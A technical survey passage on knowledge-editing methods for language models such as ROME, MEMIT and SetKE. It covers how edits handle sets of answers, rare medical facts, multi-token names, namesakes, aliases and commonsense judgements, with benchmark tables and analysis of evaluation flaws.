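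In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) describe an edit as turning a set of objects O into a set O′. Objects only in O′ are additions, those only in O are deletions, and those in both are retained. In one of their examples, Microsoft's managers change from John, Smith and Dave to Smith, Eden and Keyes. They list only John as deleted, but by their definition Dave is deleted too. Another example shows why retention matters. An edit adds San Francisco and New York to Los Angeles as filming locations of *Christine*, and the test question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. The right answer is San Francisco and Los Angeles, so a model that has learned the new locations but lost Los Angeles gets it wrong.

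The Roman Empire's continents are all answers to the same prompt, with the same subject and relation, so the key at any given position is the same for each answer. A single value therefore has to produce all the right answers, wherever the edit is made. Moving the edit to the relation, which could give John Smith's sport and country different keys, doesn't help here, and neither does reading the prompt in both directions.

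### Why the old answers lose probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each continent is one token, and the unedited model gives Europe 0.50, Asia 0.40, Africa 0.02 and everything else 0.08. The main term in ROME's loss is −ln P(Africa), which starts at 3.9 and reaches 0 only when P(Africa) is 1. If the search stops when P(Africa) is 0.98, all other answers total 0.02. If Asia keeps the same share of the non-Africa probability, it drops from 0.40 to 0.008.

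Nothing in the loss counteracts this, since ROME's penalty term applies only to the prompt "Roman Empire is a". Real edits also go about this far. In GPT-2 XL, the new object leads by an average of 97.9 percentage points, which leaves at most 2.1 points for all other answers together.

Now suppose the loss is an average over the two answers that should be right after the edit, Africa with probability p and Asia with probability q:

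loss = −½ (ln p + ln q)

Since p + q can't exceed 1, the product pq is largest when both are 0.5, so the lowest possible loss is ½ ln 4 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The lopsided result above, with 0.98 for Africa and 0.008 for Asia, has a loss of 2.4. With n answers, the minimum is ln n, reached when each has probability 1/n. One value can therefore represent a set of answers if the loss includes all of them and the search can find such a value.

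Unedited models seem to do something similar. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how models list several answers, such as the cities of a country. They found that the MLPs first promote all the answers, and the model then suppresses those it has already given. A value that makes several answers probable at once is therefore normal for the model, but one that puts nearly all the probability on Africa may leave the model with few other answers to list.

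### Adding an answer without losing the others

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, an early benchmark that tests whether old answers survive an edit. It covers 2,000 recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, depending on the group.

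Cohen and colleagues illustrate the six kinds of question by giving the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Logical generalisation tests what follows from the edit, for instance that Prince is now Nicholas's sibling. Two kinds combine the edit with another fact. One asks for the professions of Prince's siblings, and the other asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Subject aliasing repeats the question with the name Prince Roger Nelson. Relation specificity checks that Prince's mother hasn't changed, and preservation checks that Tyka Nelson is still his sibling.

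In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 100% on preservation for recent and popular facts but 20% for random ones. GPT-3 scored 100% in all three groups when Cohen and colleagues left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

These scores rest on few questions. The benchmark has about one preservation question for every two edits, and Cohen and colleagues counted a question only if the edit had succeeded and the unedited model had answered the question correctly. If preservation questions passed this filter at the average rate, about 90 remained for the random facts in GPT-2 XL. The test is also lenient. The model must give an answer "which is not" the new object, and any one of the old objects counts as correct. A model could pass by naming one of five original siblings, even if it always names the new sibling when the question doesn't exclude that answer.

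Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, tested the plain question. Their benchmark, PEAK, has 1,962 edits that add a false answer to a list and 993 that add a real one from after 2021, such as China as a host of the Winter Olympics. Each question has about ten right answers and 20 wrong ones. The wrong answers are either closely related to the new answer ("hard") or random. Ma and colleagues measure how far the old right answers have been lost with

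forgetting = 1 − (1 − F) × min(1, C)

F is the share of old right answers that are now less probable than the most probable wrong answer, with slightly more weight on the more probable ones. C is the average probability of the old right answers after the edit, divided by their average before it. Even a perfect edit may have to lower these probabilities. If ten right answers have a probability of 0.1 each and the edit adds an eleventh that is equally probable, C is 10/11 and the forgetting score is 9%.

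ROME scored 93% in Llama-2-7B. The table gives this and other results for the false additions, in per cent, using the hard wrong answers. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the least probable old one. Intrusion is the counterpart of forgetting for wrong answers, and measures how much their probability has risen.

| Method | Efficacy | Forgetting | Intrusion |
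|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.69 | 93.05 | 82.47 |
| ROME, all right answers as targets | 100.00 | 50.27 | 64.91 |
| ROME with APP | 100.00 | 43.11 | 20.14 |
| MEMIT | 99.95 | 94.26 | 84.14 |
| MEMIT, all right answers as targets | 98.29 | 48.10 | 66.72 |
| MEMIT with APP | 99.42 | 38.83 | 17.41 |

Ma and colleagues propose a repair called APP (Appending via Preservation and Prevention), which adds three terms to the editing loss. The term that contributed most keeps the right answers more probable than the wrong ones by a set margin. The other two penalise any fall in the probability of a right answer and any rise in the probability of a wrong one.

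The middle row for each method is the most informative because it separates the effect of knowing the old answers from that of the new loss terms. Including all the right answers as targets achieved more than four fifths of APP's reduction in forgetting, as expected from the probability argument. It did much less to reduce the intrusion of wrong answers, which is where APP's extra terms matter. APP trains on the same hard wrong answers used in the test, but intrusion also fell for random wrong answers it had not trained on, from 52.25% to 13.74% with ROME.

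The real additions did less damage. ROME's forgetting score for them in GPT-J was 60.48%, which fell to 31.56% with APP. Both repairs require the editor to know the old answers, though Ma and colleagues found that APP helped even when given only a few.

More recent results still show heavy losses. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 839 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits in sequence, ten requests at a time. The table shows their FF score, which corresponds to the preservation test, in per cent. JNO is their own method.

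| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 31.4 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 28.7 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| JNO | 61.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |

Each of these methods succeeded on at least 95% of the edits themselves. The scores are not comparable with the 100% from 2023, because Huang and colleagues made many edits to one model and included the failed edits in the average.

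JNO finds values for the edited fact and related facts together. It penalises large changes to a value, and does so more heavily if its key resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same. Removing this penalty lowered the preservation score in Llama-3-8B by 19.2 points. JNO also skips an edit if the values it finds don't produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requests in that model.

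For Prince's siblings, however, the fact that should stay has the same key as the edit. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on how far a value can move if the output for a preserved key must not change. When the two keys point in the same direction, this limit is zero, so protecting the output vector would rule out the edit. The edit needs to preserve the probability of "Tyka Nelson" instead, but JNO's loss has no term for that. Smaller changes to the value presumably leave more of the old probabilities intact, which would explain why the method helps anyway.

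### Replacing a set of answers

SetKE, from Wei and colleagues, is meant for edits that change a whole set of objects. It first matches the model's predictions to the objects it should predict. Suppose one prediction gives Africa a probability of 0.10 and Asia 0.20, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.60. Assigning Africa to the first and Asia to the second gives a total of 0.70, and the reverse gives 0.25. SetKE picks the assignment with the highest total, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955 for finding the best one-to-one matching. Here, Asia becomes the target for the second prediction, which already gives it a higher probability than the first does.

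SetKE then searches for a value that minimises the sum of −log P over all the target objects, plus ROME's penalty for "{subject} is a". It writes this value into several layers with MEMIT's formula, using the same key as before.

It isn't clear how much the matching contributes. Wei and colleagues do not explain how a single prompt yields several separate predictions. If every term in the summed loss uses the same next-token probabilities, as their formula suggests, the sum is the same however predictions are matched to targets. The benefit would then come from including all the targets in one loss, much as in MEMIT-Merge. The paper has no experiment that removes the matching but keeps the summed loss.

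To test the method, Wei and colleagues built EditSet from Wikidata. The part they used has about 40,900 records covering 31 relations, and each record has at least three objects. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the scores in per cent were:

| Method | Efficacy | Rewordings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 61.12 | 55.07 | 54.11 |
| ROME | 75.27 | 73.58 | 53.62 |
| SetKE | 95.90 | 91.68 | 54.14 |

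MEMIT was at a particular disadvantage. Wei and colleagues set the batch size to the number of overlapping triples in each record, so a batch apparently consisted of the conflicting requests that MEMIT's definition excludes.

A simpler repair is to join the objects into one long target, such as "Oceania, Antarctica, North America". Wei and colleagues compared this with separate objects on GPT-J, using 7,500 edits:

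| Method | Efficacy, separate | Efficacy, joined | Rewordings, separate | Rewordings, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 67.51 | 82.31 | 56.04 | 64.00 |
| ROME | 80.54 | 85.86 | 79.90 | 82.57 |
| SetKE | 90.08 | 89.43 | 90.76 | 68.68 |

Joining the objects raised MEMIT's efficacy by almost 15 points. It also brought ROME within about four points of SetKE's best result, though SetKE still led by eight points on rewordings. But a joined target fixes the order of the answers. The model learns to begin with "Oceania", which is fine for a list but makes the other answers unlikely as a first word.

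### Does overlap explain the low scores?

Wei and colleagues argue that overlap between facts is widespread in editing benchmarks, and that only 592 of 10,000 CounterFact triples are free of it. But 9,376 of the triples overlap because they share a relation and an object with another triple. For example, two organisations with headquarters in Ankara have names that produce different keys, so editing both doesn't assign two values to one key. Only 315 of the 10,000 share a subject and a relation, as the triples for the Roman Empire's continents do, and none in zsRE do.

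The same counts cast doubt on their pilot study, which compared 500 ordinary triples with 500 overlapping ones from CounterFact. ROME and MEMIT did worse on the overlapping triples, as did MEND, which trains a second network to produce edits, except on rewordings. If the 500 overlapping triples came from the same 10,000, at least 185 of them can't have shared both subject and relation, so a key collision can't explain why those were harder to edit.

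The 10,000-edit comparison has no control group of ordinary facts, so the effect of overlap is hard to separate from the general difficulty of making so many edits. A smaller run on CounterFact comes closest to a control. After 3,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME's efficacy was 56.67%, lower than its 75.27% on EditSet, although few CounterFact facts share a subject and relation. SetKE scored 70.53%, but its 14-point lead can't have much to do with sets of answers, since most of these facts have only one answer. The run did not include MEMIT, whose update formula SetKE uses.

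Better evidence comes from 3,000 EditSet cases that Wei and colleagues grouped by number of overlapping triples. Efficacy fell for every method as the number rose, especially for ROME and MEMIT.

None of these scores shows whether an edit preserves the answers that should stay. Efficacy on EditSet is the share of comparisons in which a new object is more probable than the old object it replaces, averaged over the set. Wei and colleagues' sample record changes the Byzantine Empire's continents from Europe, Africa and Asia to Oceania, Antarctica and North America, so it has no old answer to preserve. The measure also couldn't handle a retained answer such as Asia, because the old and new objects would be the same and neither could be more probable.

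A model can also score high without learning the whole set. Suppose an edit gives Oceania a probability of 0.97, Antarctica and North America 0.001 each, and the three old continents 0.0005 each. Efficacy would be 100%, but the model would almost always answer "Oceania". SetKE's 95.90% is therefore evidence that it can displace an old set of answers. The method was motivated by the example of replacing Europe while keeping Asia, which is still untested.

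### Rare medical facts

In medicine, questions about rare facts usually have several right answers. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, took facts from SNOMED CT, a database of clinical terms, and classed a fact as rare if fewer than ten PubMed abstracts mentioned both its subject and its object. Of the rare facts, 90.4% were one-to-many. Hypertension, for instance, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease.

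Much of the difficulty with one-to-many facts existed before any editing. BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, was 115.56% more accurate on one-to-one facts than on one-to-many facts. For rare facts in BioMedLM, another biomedical model, the relative gap fell from 42.19% to 16.43% after ROME edited the facts in. Part of this drop may be arithmetic, since a fixed difference becomes relatively smaller when both accuracies rise.

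The scoring also explains some of the original gap. Yi and colleagues accept only the object in the triple, so if that object is heart disease, a model that answers "stroke" gets no credit. A model that knows five right answers and gives each equally often would score 20%, compared with 100% for a one-to-one fact it knows equally well. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that multiple answers make a mismatch more likely, but they still treat the low accuracy as a sign that models struggle to comprehend such facts.

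After an edit, a model scores higher under the same scoring if it stops giving the other correct answers. If ROME makes the model answer "heart disease" every time, accuracy on that triple rises to 100%, whether or not the model still associates hypertension with stroke. ROME's success rate on the edited prompts was almost the same for rare facts (98.02%) as for the most common ones (98.66%), with a somewhat larger difference on reworded prompts (68.42% and 72.54%). Asking about each answer separately would keep the answers from competing. Studies of commonsense knowledge do this by having a model judge whether a statement is plausible.

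## Names: single tokens, split names, shared names and aliases

ROME identifies a subject by the vector at the last token of its name, so the form of the name matters. In a case study in *KnowledgeDebugger*, editing GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica" raised the model's perplexity about fiftyfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so the edited model was useless for anything else too. Editing the model to complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris" did no such damage, and neither did an edit to a prompt that begins with "Sri Lanka".

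"China" is a single token at the start of its prompt. "Germany" is also a single token, but other words come before it. "Sri Lanka" has more than one token, so its last token is never the first in the prompt.

### A one-token name at the start of a prompt

Two groups independently traced these collapses to ROME's published code: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. In the ROME paper, the update formula uses one key throughout, the average over random prefixes. The code used that average, k̄, in some places and the key from the bare prompt, kᵘ, in others. It changed W by

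Δ = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

Multiplying Δ by kᵘ gives v* − Wkᵘ, exactly the intended change, so the edit works on its own prompt. Multiplying it by k̄, which stands for the same name with other text before it, gives the intended change times

(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk̄ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

For most names the two keys are similar and this ratio is close to 1. Suppose C is the identity and k̄ = (1, 0). If kᵘ = (0.9, 0.1), the name in running text receives 1.1 times the intended change. If kᵘ = (0.01, 1), it receives 100 times the intended change, and every key that overlaps with k̄ also receives a large multiple. The update has to be this large because kᵘ has only a small component along k̄, yet the update must still move the output for kᵘ all the way to v*.

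Yang and colleagues compared edits known to cause collapse with 1,000 random others from CounterFact. In GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for the others, and in GPT-J it averaged 0.04 and 12.78. The numerators differed by a factor of about two at most. In nearly all the collapse cases for these two models, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. (The exceptions, in GPT-J, had names like "Jackson Jackson".)

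The first token's key is unusual even in an unedited model. In the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, the keys of first tokens lay 0.578 from their common centre on average, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The first token's key is therefore nearly the same whatever word begins the text. The keys converge only after layer 8, so in earlier layers they still differ from word to word.

Yang and colleagues suspect that this happens because the first token in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself. They found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, which reads in both directions. Position embeddings, which encode a token's place in the sequence, explain only part of the difference. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding lowered the average perplexity of the collapsed GPT-2 XL models from 19,878 to 1,398, but the models were still ruined. The same change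 made little difference in GPT-J.

Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B do not collapse after these edits because their tokenizers put a special start symbol before every text, which makes "China" the second token. When Yang and colleagues removed the symbol, all three models collapsed too. Llama-2-7B does collapse after 21 other edits, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Those edits do not harm the other four models, and nobody has explained why they make Llama-2-7B collapse.

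### What the repairs fixed

Both groups repaired the update by using the averaged key everywhere. Gupta's group calls this r-ROME, and Yang's group calls it C-ROME. In the GPT-2 XL collapse cases, the repair lowered the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8.

Gupta and colleagues also tried the opposite repair, p-ROME, which uses only the bare-prompt key. They ran 5,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, first separately and then one after another in the same model. The results of the sequential run, in per cent, were:

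| Version | Efficacy | Rewordings | Other subjects | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

With the original code, one bad edit could ruin the model for all later edits. The repairs prevented these sudden collapses but not the gradual damage. r-ROME's score for other subjects was 80.62% when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, about 21 points higher than after the long sequence. The repair made less difference for separate edits, raising the combined score from 89.32 to 92.22 in GPT-J and hardly changing it in GPT-2 XL.

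Gupta and colleagues conclude that the collapses are "an artifact of irregularities in the implementation of ROME". They are right, since the formula as published doesn't cause the collapses. But the repaired method, C-ROME, mostly fails to install the fact in these cases. It succeeded on the edited prompt in 5.19% of GPT-2 XL's 77 collapse cases, or about four, and in 30.59% of GPT-J's. The success rate for ordinary subjects is typically above 90%.

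The repaired edit stores the new value under the key that "China" has in the middle of a text. A prompt that starts with "China" produces a different key and gets the old answer. When Yang and colleagues put one of the random editing prefixes in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100% in both models, though it stayed low on reworded prompts (16.88% in GPT-2 XL and 32.94% in GPT-J). This shows that the edit is in the matrix, but it is little help to a user whose question begins with the name.

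The coding error therefore explains the damage to the model, but the edits fail because ROME assumes that a name has one key. These failures barely affect benchmark averages because 77 subjects are only about 0.35% of CounterFact.

For one-token names such as "China", p-ROME should work when the name starts the prompt, because it uses the key from that position. But first tokens all have nearly the same key, so the edit would probably also change what the model outputs after other opening words, and it might not work when "China" appears later in a text. This is only a prediction, because the published p-ROME scores don't list one-token names separately.

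Collapses still occur in recent work on GPT-2 XL. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), which reverses edits by masking some of the model's weights, reports that ROME edits raised mean perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51, with extreme cases in the tens of millions.

### Names split over several tokens

Most names take up several tokens, and the pieces often mean nothing by themselves. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four. For a ROME edit to single out one subject, the model must have combined the pieces by the edited layer.

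Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found signs of this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each layer, they trained a separate set of linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a token from a vector inside the model. Each probe had to identify either the token at the vector's own position, the next token, or one of the three before it. The researchers trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text, then applied them to CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2).

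The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject's name. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon failed to identify the previous token, "Star", or even the current one, "Wars", from the vector at "Wars". There was no such drop at "Star" or at tokens outside the subject. Accuracy also fell this way at the last token of ordinary words split into several tokens.

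Feucht and colleagues interpret this as the early layers overwriting the pieces with a representation of the whole. The evidence is indirect, since a linear probe can also fail when the information is still there in another form. They tried using the effect to pick out meaningful units in Wikipedia text. Of the sequences they recovered, 44.9% were multi-token words or names for Llama-2, but only 5% were for Llama-3. Many of the others were sensible phrases, such as "gold medalists", so the 5% understates how well the method works, although the method still missed almost all the names in the text.

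If early layers assemble names, an edit made too early will affect other names with the same ending. The key at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" would still mostly reflect the word "Tower", so the edit would spill over to the Willis Tower. Edits to names ending in "University" or a common surname would spill over in the same way. The overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky in the first layer fits this account, as both names presumably end in the same token. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer, so the first MLP processes each token before attention has added information from the other tokens. Two names with the same last token must therefore have identical keys there, which would explain why their overlap in that model was 1.00.

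Editing at too late a layer causes a different problem. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the subject's key in original and reworded prompts for 500 edits, at each layer from 5 to 25. In higher layers, the keys were less alike and the edits carried over to rewordings less well, probably because the vector at the name keeps taking in information from the text before it. If so, the best layer to edit would be one where the model has combined the name's tokens but hasn't yet added much information from the context.

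A model sometimes recognises a name before its last token. Feucht and colleagues note that a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff". The final word then adds little, as with "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric". An edit at "Tower" can still work, because attention can carry the identification there from the earlier tokens.

CounterFact is a poor test of whether an edit spills over to names with the same ending, because its neighbouring subjects share the edited subject's old answer rather than the ending of its name. After an edit to Gazi University, a better test would use universities in other cities.

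Published results also do not appear to break down ROME's success by the number of tokens in the subject. Familiarity may matter more than length. A model has assembled "Eiffel Tower" many times during training, but it may never have seen the name of a small village. Feucht and colleagues studied only names that the model knows, leaving open what happens with obscure or invented ones. If the model assembles an unfamiliar name less completely, the name's key should stay closer to the key of its last token alone, and editing it should cause more spillover. Sorting the results of the standard CounterFact edits by subject length and popularity would be enough to check this.

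### One name for several entities

A basketball player and a computer scientist are both called Michael Jordan. In a left-to-right model, the key at "Jordan" depends only on the text up to that word. The key can therefore reflect which man is meant in "The computer scientist Michael Jordan works at", but not in "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist, works at", where the description comes after the name.

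ROME then averages the key over random prefixes, which dilutes any clue the original prompt contained. This leaves the vector that the bare name produces, which presumably has more to do with the basketball player. An edit meant to change the computer scientist's employer would change the value that the player's facts depend on.

This matters more because models can tell namesakes apart. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a database of facts generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every entity in its answers, and so on. Each request included a short description along with the name. The model gave one set of facts for "Munich" when it was described as the Bavarian capital and another when it was described as the 2005 film.

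The result has about 1.6 million entities, of which 131,990 share 41,275 names. There are 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1". Hu and colleagues checked 100 pairs of entities with the same name, and each pair was two different entities. In another check, 98 of 100 decisions to treat two mentions of the same name as one entity were correct. One of the two mistakes merged two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart.

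They also judged 94.5% of 200 randomly chosen facts to be true, but they didn't report accuracy for namesakes separately, so the model may still mix up some namesakes' facts.

Word order in these requests matters for editing because the name comes before the description. If GPT-5.1 processes text from left to right, as earlier GPT models do, the vector at "Munich" is the same for the city and the film, because the text up to that point is identical. The model can only distinguish the two at later tokens, so a ROME edit at "Munich" would affect both.

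Hu and colleagues go further and state that language models have no native representation of entities, only of the strings that name them. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that early layers combine the pieces of a name into a single representation. The two are easier to reconcile if the representation at the name's last token stands for the name, with all its possible bearers, and later text determines which one is meant.

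No published experiment seems to have edited one of two namesakes and then tested the other, so the prediction that both would change is an inference from how ROME works. An editor could try to avoid the problem by making the description part of the subject. If the subject is "computer scientist Michael Jordan", the random prefixes go in front of the whole phrase, so the description stays next to the name. Whether this is enough depends on how much the key for that phrase overlaps with the key for "basketball player Michael Jordan". The edit might also not affect prompts that just say "Michael Jordan", even when the rest of the text is clearly about computer science.

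Names like "Faculty of Law" are easier to fix because people often add the university afterwards. If the subject is "Faculty of Law, University of Vienna", its last token is "Vienna" or a piece of it, and by then the model has processed the words that distinguish this faculty from others.

*GPTKB Studio* (2026) makes a proper experiment more practical because it runs the same procedure on any language model and on a chosen topic. Researchers could use it to list what an open model outputs about each namesake before and after an edit.

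### Several names for one entity

Aliases cause the opposite problem. An edit to "Lionel Messi" should also apply to "Messi" and to the nickname "La Pulga", but nothing in ROME's formula refers to the person, so the edit changes the output for each name only in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the edited one. Suppose the overlap is 0.9 for the surname and 0.2 for the nickname. The output for "Messi" then shifts by 90% of the full amount, which is probably enough to change the answer, while "La Pulga" probably keeps the old one.

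Surnames have an advantage because they usually end in the same token as the full name. This helps less when the surname has another common meaning. For example, "Jordan" alone may produce a key closer to the country's. Translated names and inflected endings add more variants.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, tested aliases directly. They took zsRE questions and replaced the subject with an alias or synonym. These are the results for GPT-J, in per cent:

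| Method | Edited question | Rewording | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 37.42 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 27.73 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 54.70 | 49.20 | 72.96 |
| T-Patcher | 97.12 | 94.95 | 96.65 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 88.77 |

T-Patcher adds a new neuron to the model's last layer for each edit, while IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt. ROME and MEMIT lose most of their success when an alias replaces the subject's name, though they still work well with other rewording. A larger model helped only a little. In GPT-NeoX, ROME scored 44.57% on aliases and MEMIT scored 30.98%.

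Fine-tuning scored higher on aliases than on the edited questions, which suggests that the columns aren't strictly comparable. Its high alias score is also less impressive because an edit that changes almost everything about a subject will reach the subject's other names too. On a separate test of whether other facts about the subject stay the same, fine-tuning scored 12.88%, compared with 78.94% for ROME.

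IKE's result is more informative. With the new fact in the prompt, GPT-J could usually apply it to the alias, so the model must often have encoded that the two names refer to the same thing. ROME's edit didn't use that information.

The results on RippleEdits are much more favourable. Cohen and colleagues report scores of at least 86.8% on aliases for every model, method and group of facts they tested.

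Much of the gap probably comes from RippleEdits' filter, which keeps only successful edits and questions that the unedited model could already answer. The remaining aliases are therefore ones the model already associates strongly with the subject, and their keys are more likely to resemble the main name's key. Yao and colleagues describe no such filter for aliases, so some of ROME's failures may involve names that GPT-J did not associate with the subject before the edit.

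The scoring also differs. RippleEdits lets the model write up to 20 tokens and accepts the answer if it appears anywhere in that text, while Yao and colleagues compare the model's most probable answer with the target. RippleEdits also phrases its questions with fixed templates that put the relation before the name, such as "The date of birth of … is". If the edit and the alias question use the same template, the text before the name is identical, which should make the keys more similar.

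The lower scores are probably closer to what a user would see, since users don't first check whether a model knows an alias. They are also more consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that rephrasing a name in Llama-2 changes its key a lot and makes many ROME edits fail.

*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark of 311,000 edits from 25 subject areas. A single test question may combine an alias with a reversed relation or a further step of reasoning. On these questions, ROME raised GPT-J's score from 33.04% to 45.33% but slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's, from 51.81% to 51.38%. Most editing methods did worse when a question combined a new wording with other names for the subject and object than when only the wording changed.

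Descriptions are harder still, because they may share no tokens with the name. In informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome had an effect only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". After an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her by one of her films. However, an edit to cheddar's place of origin affected the answer for "cheese" even more than the answer for "cheddar". Key overlap is therefore not a reliable sign that two phrases refer to the same thing.

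An editor with a list of aliases, such as those in Wikidata, could include each alias in a MEMIT batch with the same new object. The aliases have different keys, so the edits shouldn't collide as several facts about John Smith do. But short aliases are often shared. Adding "Jordan" to the batch would make the edit affect more questions about Michael Jordan, but also more questions about the country.

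## Commonsense judgements

The truth of "Soil absorbs oil" depends as much on the verb and the object as on the subject. Changing any one of the three words can make the sentence false. Rocks don't absorb oil, soil doesn't absorb fire, and soil doesn't kick oil. The sentence is therefore not a fact about soil in the way that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" is a fact about the Space Needle.

The plausibility of a sentence also depends on its word order. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) uses pairs of sentences in which the two nouns are swapped. The swap makes "The teacher bought the laptop" impossible, but "The nanny tutored the boy" only less likely. *Plausibility Vaccine* (2025) measures how strongly verbs attract particular subjects and objects, and concludes that predictions of plausibility should combine the two associations.

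ROME computes its key at a single position. At "soil", a left-to-right model hasn't processed the rest of the sentence, so the key is the same for "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs fire". One stored value has to help produce "True" for the first and "False" for the second. John Smith's sport and country also shared a key, but their answers were different words. Here every answer is "True" or "False", so an edit that makes the model output "True" for one statement about soil may do the same for many others.

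### A true-or-false task

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) were the first to edit such judgements, in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. (This is a different group from the one that repaired ROME's code.) They gave GPT-2 a whole statement and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. A prompt such as "People eat" would have had several correct completions.

They used two datasets, in the versions from Porada, Suleman and colleagues' *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021). PEP3k has 3,062 statements about physical events, such as "A man swallows a paintball". 20Q has 5,096 statements that people wrote while playing twenty questions, such as "Sunglasses block sun".

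GPT-2 XL correctly judged 51.30% of a sample of statements from PEP3k and 51.87% of a sample from 20Q, barely better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,225 labelled statements from PEP3k and another on 2,006 from 20Q. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which is close to accuracy here, to about 76 on both test sets. The researchers then used editing to correct the remaining errors.

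The fine-tuning makes the results harder to interpret because the edits change a skill that the model had only just acquired. The places where they work may reflect how fine-tuning taught it to answer "True" or "False" and have little to do with where it first learned about soil. The near-chance starting score also doesn't prove that GPT-2 lacked the knowledge, since a model can assign a higher probability to a plausible sentence than to an implausible one and still fail when asked to judge them. Newer models don't need this fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024), GPT-4's plausibility ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.76 and 0.92. Repeating the edits on such a model would remove the doubt about fine-tuning.

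Gupta and colleagues ran causal tracing with noise added to the subject, the verb or the object in turn. GPT-2 XL showed no clear pattern before fine-tuning. Afterwards, restoring a vector had a strong effect in the early layers at the last token of the noised part. On PEP3k the effect peaked at layer 5 for subjects and verbs and at layer 12 for objects, compared with layer 15 for the encyclopedic facts in the ROME paper. These traces confirm that all three words matter, but they are of little use for choosing which one to edit, because restoring the word that received the noise is bound to help.

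The resulting method, MEMIT-CSK (for "commonsense knowledge"), differs from MEMIT in that it can take the key from the last token of the subject, the verb or the object, and it tries more layers. MEMIT edits a block of layers that ends at the peak of the trace. Suppose the effect climbs from 0 in layer 1 to 0.3 in layer 4, peaks at 0.5 in layer 5, then drops to 0.4 in layers 6 and 7 and 0.3 in layer 8, and keeps falling. MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5. The block of five with the highest average is layers 4 to 8, at 0.38, so MEMIT-CSK tries that block as well. It selects the position, layers and learning rate that do best on a small validation set, then uses them on the test set.

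### Subject, verb or object

These are the F1 scores for GPT-2 XL on the test sets:

| Method | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 76.47 | 75.77 |
| More fine-tuning, stopped at its best point | 80.93 | 77.36 |
| Edit at the last subject token | 84.72 | 86.46 |
| Edit at the last verb token | 91.90 | 79.03 |
| Edit at the last object token | 86.69 | 88.09 |

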